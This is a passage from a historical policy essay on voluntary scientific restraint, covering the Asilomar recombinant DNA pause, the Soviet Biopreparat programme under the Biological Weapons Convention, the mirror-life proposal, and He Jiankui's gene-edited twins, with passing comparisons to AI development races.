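The field was also small, and its leaders had committed to the pause. Boyer and Cohen, whose technique had given them a head start, both signed the letter. A laboratory deciding whether to wait could see that its strongest rivals had promised to wait too, and conditional cooperators rely on that kind of expectation. Waiting also meant giving up little, since the pause covered only some experiments and a meeting to review it was due within months.

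Biologists also had self-interested reasons to comply. Laboratory workers would have been among the first people exposed to a dangerous organism. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists feared for their own safety first, then soon realized that a breach could damage public trust in them and threaten their research. Berg later recalled, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions on molecular biology.

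It is harder to say how much researchers' restraint depended on money. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist and former RAC member, writes in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, then the NIH director, that the NIH and the National Science Foundation funded most of this research. Researchers knew that breaking the guidelines could put their grants at risk. But during the seven-month pause there were no guidelines yet, and the NIH had not made restraint a condition of funding, though some applicants may have worried about how grant reviewers would view a breach. The voluntary pause is therefore better evidence than the later period of what the norm could do alone.

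Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School helped draft the guidelines but disagreed with them, calling the dangers "imaginary". In late 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and the NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout and that the problem was paperwork, though Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee to speed up its approval. Fear of the organisms can't explain why he complied. He may have felt bound by rules he had helped write, but the suspension showed that a researcher could have grants suspended merely on suspicion of breaking them.

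### The uncertified vector

The first confirmed breach happened in a race to clone the gene for insulin. A group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was competing with teams at Harvard and the City of Hope hospital. The UCSF group wanted to use pBR322, a plasmid developed there that worked better than the older ones. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved pBR322 but asked for more data before the NIH director certified it for use. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher, heard about the approval through a chain of telephone calls and began work. He apparently did not know that approval and certification were different.

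At a meeting on 4 February, members of the group learned that nobody had certified the plasmid. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the existing ones until at least early March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, and the group repeated the work with an older plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified in April. In May the laboratory's leaders, William Rutter and Howard Goodman, announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference, without mentioning the breach.

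Rutter had told a senior NIH official about it by telephone, and later testified that he had spoken so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The chair of UCSF's biosafety committee first heard rumours of the breach in May, through a laboratory technician. He discussed it with Rutter and Goodman and raised it with his committee in June, but the committee did not get the full details or report the breach to the NIH. The head of the NIH office responsible for the guidelines apparently first heard of it in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called him with questions. Wade published the story on 30 September. The following month, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were questioning how the Californians had worked so fast under the guidelines while a Harvard group was taking much longer.

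The immediate consequences were minor. The group had to repeat its experiment, and Rutter and Boyer faced questions at a Senate hearing, but the investigations by UCSF and the NIH led to no further action. Waiting until pBR322 was certified on 7 July would have set the group back nearly six months in a race. The plasmid also turned out to be safer than the alternatives, so the breach endangered nobody.

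A more serious consequence came nearly two decades later, in the university's lawsuit against the drug company Eli Lilly over an insulin patent. The trial judge found in 1995 that the researchers had knowingly kept using pBR322, or DNA obtained with it, and that the evidence supported Lilly's claim that their published results came from this work, not from pMB9, the plasmid named in their paper. The university contested the ruling before the Federal Circuit in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), so these findings are one judge's view of disputed evidence. If they are right, publication was a weaker check than it seemed, because readers could see that the group had worked surprisingly fast but not which plasmid it had used.

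Cook-Deegan knows of only one other violation of the guidelines in this period, so the breach does not seem to have led rivals to abandon them. The delay in exposing the breach may have helped. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and the following years, and Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the breach had come out in the spring of 1977, it might have led to a stricter law.

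### Cline's experiment abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 he asked a university committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He had promised the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it because he thought it was more likely to work. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy.

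Rumours spread among blood researchers, including W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who also hoped to develop gene therapy. Anderson told the bioethicist at the NIH's hospital, who telephoned Cline. Cline denied having done the experiments. The NIH wrote to UCLA in September asking what had happened, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. As at UCSF, people in the field were talking about the breach before any official system detected it, and a journalist made it public.

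The NIH could penalize Cline even though he had gone abroad, because by then its guidelines covered recombinant DNA work sponsored by any institution that received NIH support. He resigned as head of his department, and the NIH cut off funding from one grant and put conditions on the others. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to relevant funding applications. He appealed, but in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the decision to withhold $162,283. Cook-Deegan judges that the damage to Cline's reputation was the larger penalty, and a fitting one if he had broken the rules to win fame.

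The case is weaker evidence about voluntary norms than its fame suggests, because Cline's most serious offence was breaking binding federal regulations on research with human subjects. The punishment also came after he had exposed two patients to an untested procedure, and the appeal ended more than two years after the experiments. Such a penalty may deter the next researcher, but it cannot undo irreversible harm from a first breach. His rivals did not follow him, and the RAC took on the review of gene therapy proposals. In 1990 Anderson was among the researchers who carried out the first authorized transfer of genes into a patient.

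### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

Private companies generally followed the guidelines too, although the NIH had no grants to take away from them. By 1980 Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting proposals to the RAC. This is the clearest sign that the rules influenced organizations the NIH did not fund, but the companies also had practical reasons to comply. Congress was considering laws, and several local governments had already imposed restrictions. Companies that wanted to manufacture drugs needed to grow bacteria in large volumes, which the Asilomar participants had treated as riskier. Approval from a respected public committee could reassure neighbours and officials. Fredrickson believed that the RAC's help had prevented delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory.

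Research on in vitro fertilization, by contrast, moved to private clinics when the US government refused to fund it for most of the period from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s. Cook-Deegan notes that the government thereby lost the chance to control or even monitor the work. Many researchers and their patients saw nothing wrong with it, whereas biologists in companies and universities shared an interest in keeping recombinant DNA safe and publicly acceptable. Refusing money stopped federally funded projects in both fields, but whether private researchers held back depended on what people outside the NIH believed and feared.

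### Criticisms and the view after fifty years

Critics object that the scientists wrote their own rules. Walters, who admires the conference, concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting only partly public. The 16 reporters who attended had to agree not to publish until the meeting ended. The NIH later answered part of this objection by holding the RAC's meetings in public and, in late 1978, adding more members from outside science, but by then scientists had already decided which dangers to consider.

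The Asilomar statement dealt with accidents. It contained no plan for someone who wanted to make a dangerous organism, and it did not address whether people should alter human genes. Biologists knew about the ethical questions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history published around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, describes Berg corresponding about them with the bioethicist Leon Kass before the conference. The best defence of leaving them out is that experiments could help to settle a dispute about safety, and the biologists could relax their rules as evidence came in, whereas American arguments over fetal research, which were about moral beliefs, went on for decades. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into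 force a month after the conference. It is reasonable for scientists to deal with accidents and leave weapons to the treaty, provided the treaty works.

The feared harm never appeared, but that doesn't make the decision to pause unreasonable. Some scientists complained early about the drawbacks of caution. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that researchers trying to control cancer should accept some risk. Walters replies that nobody in 1974 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and he estimates that Asilomar and the RAC caused a total delay of two or three years at most.

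The pause can teach only a limited amount about a race, because scientists delayed only some experiments by a few months and nobody could have won a decisive or permanent advantage by defecting. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubts that scientists would have accepted a permanent limit on their speed. The insulin race supports his doubt, because a leading group bent the rules to save time once a famous result was within reach, even though the group depended on NIH funding.

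Later scientists nevertheless treated Asilomar as a model. Some of its organizers helped lead the 2015 call for restraint in editing inheritable human genes, but the first gene-edited babies were born three years later. The 2025 histories also show that Europeans contributed to the restraint usually credited to American scientists. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean. A British working party had reported to Parliament on the same hazards a month before Asilomar.

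### A norm against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed a norm against creating mirror life, which nobody could yet build. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse this throughout its cell. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the idea once excited biologists, who hoped that such organisms would be unable to interact with other life and so would be safe to use in industry. CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the 38 scientists' conclusion that mirror bacteria could instead endanger other living things, because natural predators might be unable to consume them and immune systems might fail to stop them. They argued that nobody should create mirror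 life unless new evidence dispelled these concerns.

The appeal has won wide support. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists an expert meeting convened by the British government in January 2025, conferences in Paris and Manchester, and an endorsement by Germany's biosafety commission that September. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quoted the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agreed with its title, but reported that preventing the creation of mirror life was proving difficult. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical, perhaps ten to thirty years away, and the policy discussion as only emerging.

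Acting this early has an advantage that the Berg committee lacked. No laboratory is close to winning a race, so researchers can agree to stop before they have careers and investments to protect. The organism would also endanger whoever made it, which gives even an actor indifferent to moral norms a reason to hold back, but only if it believes the warning.

The boundary is hard to draw, though. Researchers already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA, which may lead to better medicines, and they are working on mirror enzymes and systems for making proteins outside cells. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* treats these as early steps towards a complete mirror organism. A laboratory could keep moving closer to one without breaking the norm.

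The stated way to end the restriction on mirror life may also be much harder to use. After Asilomar, biologists could test weakened bacteria and relax the rules as they learned more. Experts at the British meeting warned that people would not understand many of the risks of mirror life unless someone created it, which the norm is meant to prevent. They also saw a need for new methods of detecting it. The norm may have to hold for decades, rather than the seven months of the 1974 pause, while the technical obstacles that now protect it gradually disappear.

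## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 ban

The Asilomar biologists left the problem of weapons to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive other states' ratifications. In 1974, after signing the convention but before it came into force, the Soviet leadership set up a new organization to develop biological weapons in secret, and the programme became the largest the world has known.

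### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), members of the 1972 convention agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to transfer them to anyone.

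The ban depends on what a state intends to do with its microbes. It covers microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Outsiders can find it hard to tell permitted from forbidden work. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how Soviet researchers made harmless vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same resistance in a virulent strain would make infections caused by a weapon harder to treat.

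The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that Russia now holds. The ban was therefore little more binding than a moral promise for a government that could hide its laboratories and block an investigation.

For some actors, the ban is more than a moral promise. Members must enforce it on their own territory, so a company or a scientist can be prosecuted for breaking it. A written ban also gives other governments grounds for penalties, which matter to a state that depends on trade or has lost a war, as Iraq had when UN inspectors arrived in 1991. The Soviet government controlled its own courts and newspapers, and had little reason to fear prosecutions at home or penalties from abroad.

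### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. The new organization, Biopreparat, gave the work a civilian cover and access to modern genetics. It had five main research institutes with military tasks, three pilot plants and five factories that could serve civilian or military purposes. Officially it made medicines and vaccines, and it did make real medical products, so its managers could give a partly true answer when asked what the buildings were for.

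The Soviet government founded Biopreparat three months before the Berg letter appeared. To make weapons, Biopreparat's scientists went on to engineer bacteria that resisted several antibiotics and others that produced harmful peptides (short chains of amino acids). The letter's signatories had feared creating such organisms by accident.

Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director before he moved to the United States in 1992, said that it had more than 30,000 employees and that the whole programme, including laboratories under the ministries of defence and agriculture, had about 60,000. He was describing a secret organization largely from memory. The figures also don't show how many people were making weapons, since many employees worked on ordinary medicines and managers told others only a cover story.

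### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After British and West German newspapers reported the deaths, American intelligence analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, the analysts found signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. In March 1980, during the first review conference of the 1972 convention in Geneva, the United States publicly asked for an explanation. The Soviet government again blamed contaminated meat.

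Many Western scientists came to accept that story. The United States had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia, known as "yellow rain", and scientists had found that samples of the supposed toxin were bee droppings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for both accusations "largely discredited", but it was wrong about Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to debunk yellow rain, had also found the Soviet account of the outbreak plausible, but he kept asking to investigate it there and was able to do so in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

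His team interviewed victims' relatives and collected documents that officials had failed to confiscate. Local pathologists who had examined the dead in 1979 also helped. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where the victims lived and worked. Most were in a narrow zone from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died farther south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The line matched the wind direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, not mainly in a zone downwind of the site. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the site into the air.

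The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported 68 deaths. The full toll is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists competing figures of 66 deaths among 96 cases in Soviet reports, about 105 deaths according to witnesses, and as many as a thousand in one article. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the rest of the city.

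The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not why the army had it. The general in charge of Russia's biological defences said the site had been developing a vaccine in 1979, though he also doubted that the anthrax had come from there. The convention allows vaccine work, so tracing the leak did not by itself prove a breach. Other governments needed evidence from people inside the programme to prove one.

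### Defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first defector to reveal the size of the programme. When he defected to Britain in 1989, Biopreparat had existed for fifteen years, and the programme he described was ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. Hobbes warned the Foole that he could not count on his confederates' mistakes, but in this case Western governments were mistaken for long enough that the Soviet Union could build a biological weapons industry.

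Even then the Soviet Union faced few consequences for the breach. The American and British governments protested in private, partly because they were negotiating larger agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev and did not want to weaken him. Hoffman (2010) published internal documents showing that Soviet leaders debated how to handle the cover-up and rebuffed the protests. In January 1991 the Soviets let American and British experts visit some of Biopreparat's institutes. Their hosts concealed or explained away the military work, but the visitors left more suspicious than before.

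According to the U.S. State Department (2025), President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, also acknowledged in 1992 that the anthrax had come from Compound 19, though the newspaper Dawn notes that he never explained how. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits to suspected sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, before Western inspectors could enter the main military laboratories.

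Denials continued after Yeltsin's admission. In *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001) blamed the outbreak on foreign sabotage with anthrax strains from South Africa and North America.

### Why Soviet leaders broke the ban

Many Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating as well. President Nixon had announced in November 1969 that the country would give up biological weapons, but Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe it. American intelligence agencies may have encouraged their disbelief by using double agents during the Cold War to feed the Soviet Union false reports about American weapons research. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that some of these reports described a secret biological programme continuing after Nixon's announcement. It is uncertain whether the reports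 influenced the leaders who approved Biopreparat.

If the Soviet leaders did believe that the United States was cheating, they may have been willing to comply as long as it did, and verification could have corrected their mistake. In late 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites. He came away convinced that the American programme had ended, and he resigned soon afterwards.

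But suspicion alone doesn't explain the programme well. Leading Soviet biologists had their own reason to promote it. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories had Stalin's support, and by promising the army new weapons, biologists could get money and equipment for modern research. Guarding against an American breach would also have required much less than factories able to produce anthrax by the ton. The programme continued under Gorbachev, after years in which Soviet intelligence could have looked for an American equivalent. Fear of American cheating probably made Biopreparat easier to approve and later gave the people who ran it a reason to continue.

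### Whether the ban helped the violator

A norm without verification can give violators an advantage, as when only one developer in the race model keeps a pledge. The Soviet Union could sign the convention, be seen as having given up biological weapons, and prepare them while its main rival did not. The convention also promotes the exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and an agency that appeared civilian could make use of that exchange.

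However, the convention did not disarm the United States, because Nixon had renounced biological weapons more than two years before he signed it. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and that biological weapons were unreliable in battle. They feared that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Renouncing biological weapons would also please critics of the war in Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides.

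The convention may have mattered more after 1979. Without it, suspicion over Sverdlovsk might have led the United States to restart its programme. The United States kept to the ban and spent more on defences against biological attack. The Soviet Union therefore stayed ahead in offensive weapons for longer than it might have in an open race. But an open race could also have produced two large programmes and more accidents.

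The Soviet Union seems to have gained little from its lead. It never used the weapons against the West, which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and a secret arsenal could not deter an enemy that did not know about it. The programme consumed money and scarce scientific talent, and the Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens. The ban gave the Soviet Union an advantage over its rivals, but not one it could use to defeat them. The same kind of cheating would be far more rewarding with a technology that let the leader defeat its rivals before they could respond.

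### Conscience or low military value

Most states have never built biological weapons. Moral revulsion may be one reason. The preamble to the 1972 convention says that using them would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" (text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative). But states might also have avoided the weapons because they were not much use.

Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that biological weapons have low military value. They are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and just as likely to infect the attacker. His claim that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car overlooks the Japanese army's plague attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Not every army agreed that the weapons had little value. American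 tests over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread biological agents over very large areas, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability.

Many people found chemical weapons just as repugnant as biological ones, and the Geneva Protocol banned the use of both. But armies considered chemical weapons more useful, so diplomats separated the two and dealt with biological weapons first. The preamble to the 1972 convention calls it "a first possible step" towards agreement on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons for two more decades, and gave them up only under a treaty with an inspectorate. They had accepted an unverified ban only on the weapon they thought they could do without. Since moral disapproval of the two was similar, the difference in military value probably explains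 much of the early restraint.

The norm still had effects that low military value can't explain. If these weapons had just been useless, nobody would have needed to hide a programme behind a civilian agency or maintain a false story about meat for more than a decade. Secrecy also made it harder to train troops or show the weapons to allies. Like the American excuses for land mines that Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, the Soviet lies are evidence that the norm existed, but the work continued, so they don't show restraint. Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes in the 1980s. The norm probably influenced decisions most in countries where few officials wanted biological weapons anyway, since modest harm to the country's reputation could be enough reason to decide against them.

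### The failed protocol and the talks since

Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators when another member suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose secret biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

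The Soviet case gives some support to that objection, since Biopreparat's managers misled visitors in 1991. But those visits also raised new suspicions, and an organization with tens of thousands of employees would have had to hide much more from inspectors who could keep coming back. The United States also had secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American researchers had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study defences against it. The government said this was legal, but other states had no way to check, which was one reason they wanted the protocol.

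Instead of undergoing inspections, treaty members exchange annual reports on their laboratories and defensive research. They have made only a political commitment to report, so reporting is in effect voluntary. The U.S. State Department counted more than 110 reports in 2024 from the treaty's 186 member states. The department's April 2025 findings suggest that a report may reveal very little.

| Country | American finding | Annual reports |
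|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the convention | Reports "nothing new to declare" on defensive research and omits its military sites |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the convention | An empty report in 1990 and none since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Toxin research raises concerns | One every year since 1989, with no mention of an offensive programme it allegedly ran until at least the late 1980s |

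These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and much of the evidence is secret. The State Department says it cannot determine whether China has eliminated its old programme. China is also not covered by American AI companies' promises to slow down. The penalties are not severe either. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on several Russian government bodies and companies linked to chemical and biological weapons, but it held no talks with Russia that year about Russian breaches of the convention.

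Russia has made accusations too, and in 2022 it brought the first formal complaint under the convention to the Security Council, alleging military work at American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its proposal for an investigation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia renewed the charge in June 2026, citing newly released American documents that included a map of laboratories studying plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, so the map does not show a breach. Without trusted inspectors, governments have no convincing way to disprove false accusations and can dismiss real evidence as propaganda.

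Outside governments still have to ask for information after an accident. In October 2026, after the reported death of a worker from an anti-plague institute in Siberia, the United States sent Russia a formal diplomatic complaint and requested more details, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026). *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency on plague lab death* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization also pressed Russia for openness, while Russia's health watchdog said there was no risk of an epidemic. Neither report contains evidence of weapons work. News of the death spread much faster than news of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which took months to reach Western newspapers.

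Negotiators have returned to verification, one of seven subjects before a working group that must make recommendations to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the August session made progress on a body to follow scientific developments, but left deep disagreement over controls on transferring materials and technology. The group then had five days of negotiation left. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Members take decisions by consensus, so a government that is violating the ban can block the inspections that might expose it.

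## The first gene-edited babies and what followed

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The work breached a scientific norm, but he seems to have expected admiration for it. He had kept it secret only until he was ready to publish, whereas the Soviet government hid its breach of the weapons ban for as long as it could.

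Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. Doctors already edit other cells, called somatic cells, to treat diseases such as sickle cell, but patients don't pass those changes on. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell changes the sequence there as it repairs the cut. Sometimes CRISPR cuts in the wrong place, or the cell makes a faulty repair. CRISPR can also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo that passes may still have errors in the rest.

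### The norm before 2018

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organizing committee and Paul Berg sat on it, both veterans of Asilomar. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible" to use heritable editing on patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, weighing the risks against the benefits and the alternatives, and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators also had to oversee any such use. The committee found that no proposal yet met these conditions. It supported laboratory research on embryos but said that nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

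The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took a more permissive line fourteen months later. Their report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), said regulators might allow clinical trials under ten conditions:

- no reasonable alternative exists
- the purpose is to prevent a serious disease or condition
- researchers edit only genes that convincing evidence shows to cause that disease or strongly predispose people to it
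- they change those genes only to versions that are common in the population and associated with ordinary health
- credible earlier studies show the risks and likely benefits
- regulators supervise the trial rigorously
- researchers plan to follow up the children and later generations
- they are as open as patients' privacy allows
- the public takes part in continuing reassessment of the benefits and risks
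- reliable oversight prevents the technique from spreading to other uses

The report no longer asked for a broad consensus beforehand, and its committee conceded that the criteria were "necessarily vague".

China had stricter rules on paper. Health ministry standards for fertility clinics from 2003 banned genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. Ethical guidelines for stem cell research from the same year let scientists grow research embryos for up to 14 days but not implant them in a womb. But no criminal law dealt specifically with edited embryos, and the regulations on fertility clinics set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about $4,500. He Jiankui was therefore bound by written rules as well as a moral norm, though the written penalty was trivial.

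### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructs the experiment. In January 2017, He told a small meeting in California that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems. He applied to a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee for permission to do so five weeks later, three weeks after the National Academies published their report. The application predicted a great achievement in science and medicine, and mentioned the 2010 Nobel Prize for in vitro fertilization (IVF). Seven people apparently signed it, including a chairman who had been a director of He's company. The hospital later said that its committee had never met on the matter and that it suspected forgery.

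He Jiankui used an AIDS charity to recruit couples in which the man had HIV. Standard sperm washing would keep the virus from the embryo, so the edit was meant to protect the children from infection later in life and spare them the stigma their parents had suffered. The first two couples agreed in June 2017 after a 50-minute meeting. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* adds that the couples received treatment and allowances worth $40,000, which may have impaired their judgement, and that nobody suggested other ways to prevent HIV.

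A first transfer of an edited embryo failed. By April 2018 another woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twins that October. He Jiankui's own data showed that the editing had only partly worked. One girl had changes in both copies of CCR5, but the other kept one normal copy, so she would not be resistant to HIV. Neither girl had the natural protective variant, a deletion of 32 DNA letters found mostly in people of European descent. They had new mutations instead, whose effects nobody had studied in people. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, even people with two copies of the natural variant can catch some strains of HIV.

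He Jiankui planned to publish a paper and give the Associated Press an exclusive story a month or two after the second international summit, in Hong Kong. But he had also described the project in a Chinese clinical trial registry, where Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found it. Regalado's story appeared on 26 November, the day before the summit began. The Associated Press then reported the births, and He released five unfinished videos defending his work. Two days later he told the summit that a second woman was pregnant.

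The biologists of 1974 could expect that anyone who broke their pause would have to reveal the work to get credit for it. He Jiankui also had to reveal his work to get credit, but this did not deter him because he expected publication to win him praise.

### Whether the statements left him room

On the day the news broke, the bioethicist Alta Charo, who had helped write the 2017 report, asked He over dinner whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied. But his work failed to meet several of them. Sperm washing was a reasonable alternative, at least for preventing infection by the father. A normal CCR5 gene does not cause disease, the edits did not produce common, healthy versions of the gene, and the work was secret.

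Still, the criteria were loose enough for He to argue that no alternative would protect a child from HIV for life. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* calls the criteria ambiguous, starting with the requirement that there be no reasonable alternatives, and argues that the report threw the door wide open. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut told Cohen that scientific leaders had contributed to the experiment by failing to draw a bright enough line. But Richard Hynes, another member of the 2017 committee, said it was "straining the facts" to find any licence in the report, and Charo doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He.

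Charo is probably right about He Jiankui, who ignored the clear 2015 rule against starting a pregnancy. But the vagueness may have mattered more for the people around him. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, advised him against the experiment and then told him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory processes. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, told him to deal with the ethics. Under a flat prohibition, there would have been no approval to seek, and anyone who heard that He had approval would have known something was wrong.

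### Those who knew

Ryan Ferrell, who handled He's publicity, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before it became public. Their reactions varied widely. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had also worked on the 2017 report, angrily told He in January 2018 why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked He out of it. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist and Benjamin Hurlbut's father, hoped a friendly relationship with He would slow him down. Neither knew the trial was already under way.

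Others learned in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant. Quake replied that this was "quite an achievement". Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, objected that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked to hear no more about it. Mello did not report it either. In *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, Choi and Marchione (2019) found from his emails that he remained an adviser. Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut of wrongdoing without publishing its evidence.

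By April it was too late to prevent the twins' conception, but a public warning that spring might have prevented the second pregnancy, which was still at an early stage in November. Martin Cline's experiment in 1980 came to light partly because a rival told a bioethicist at the NIH, which was funding Cline. The Americans who knew about He had no such body to report him to, and Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed creating one in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*. It would not solve the whole problem, because most of the people Cohen describes disapproved but treated the matter as a private disagreement with a colleague, and a violator faces no penalty from a norm if disapproval stays private.

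Their silence may also have misled He about how others would judge him. He had heard strong objections, but he also had a signed approval form, a polite hearing from famous scientists and interest from businesspeople. In Bicchieri's theory, this would be a mistaken normative expectation, because he underestimated how many people thought he ought not to go ahead.

### The punishment

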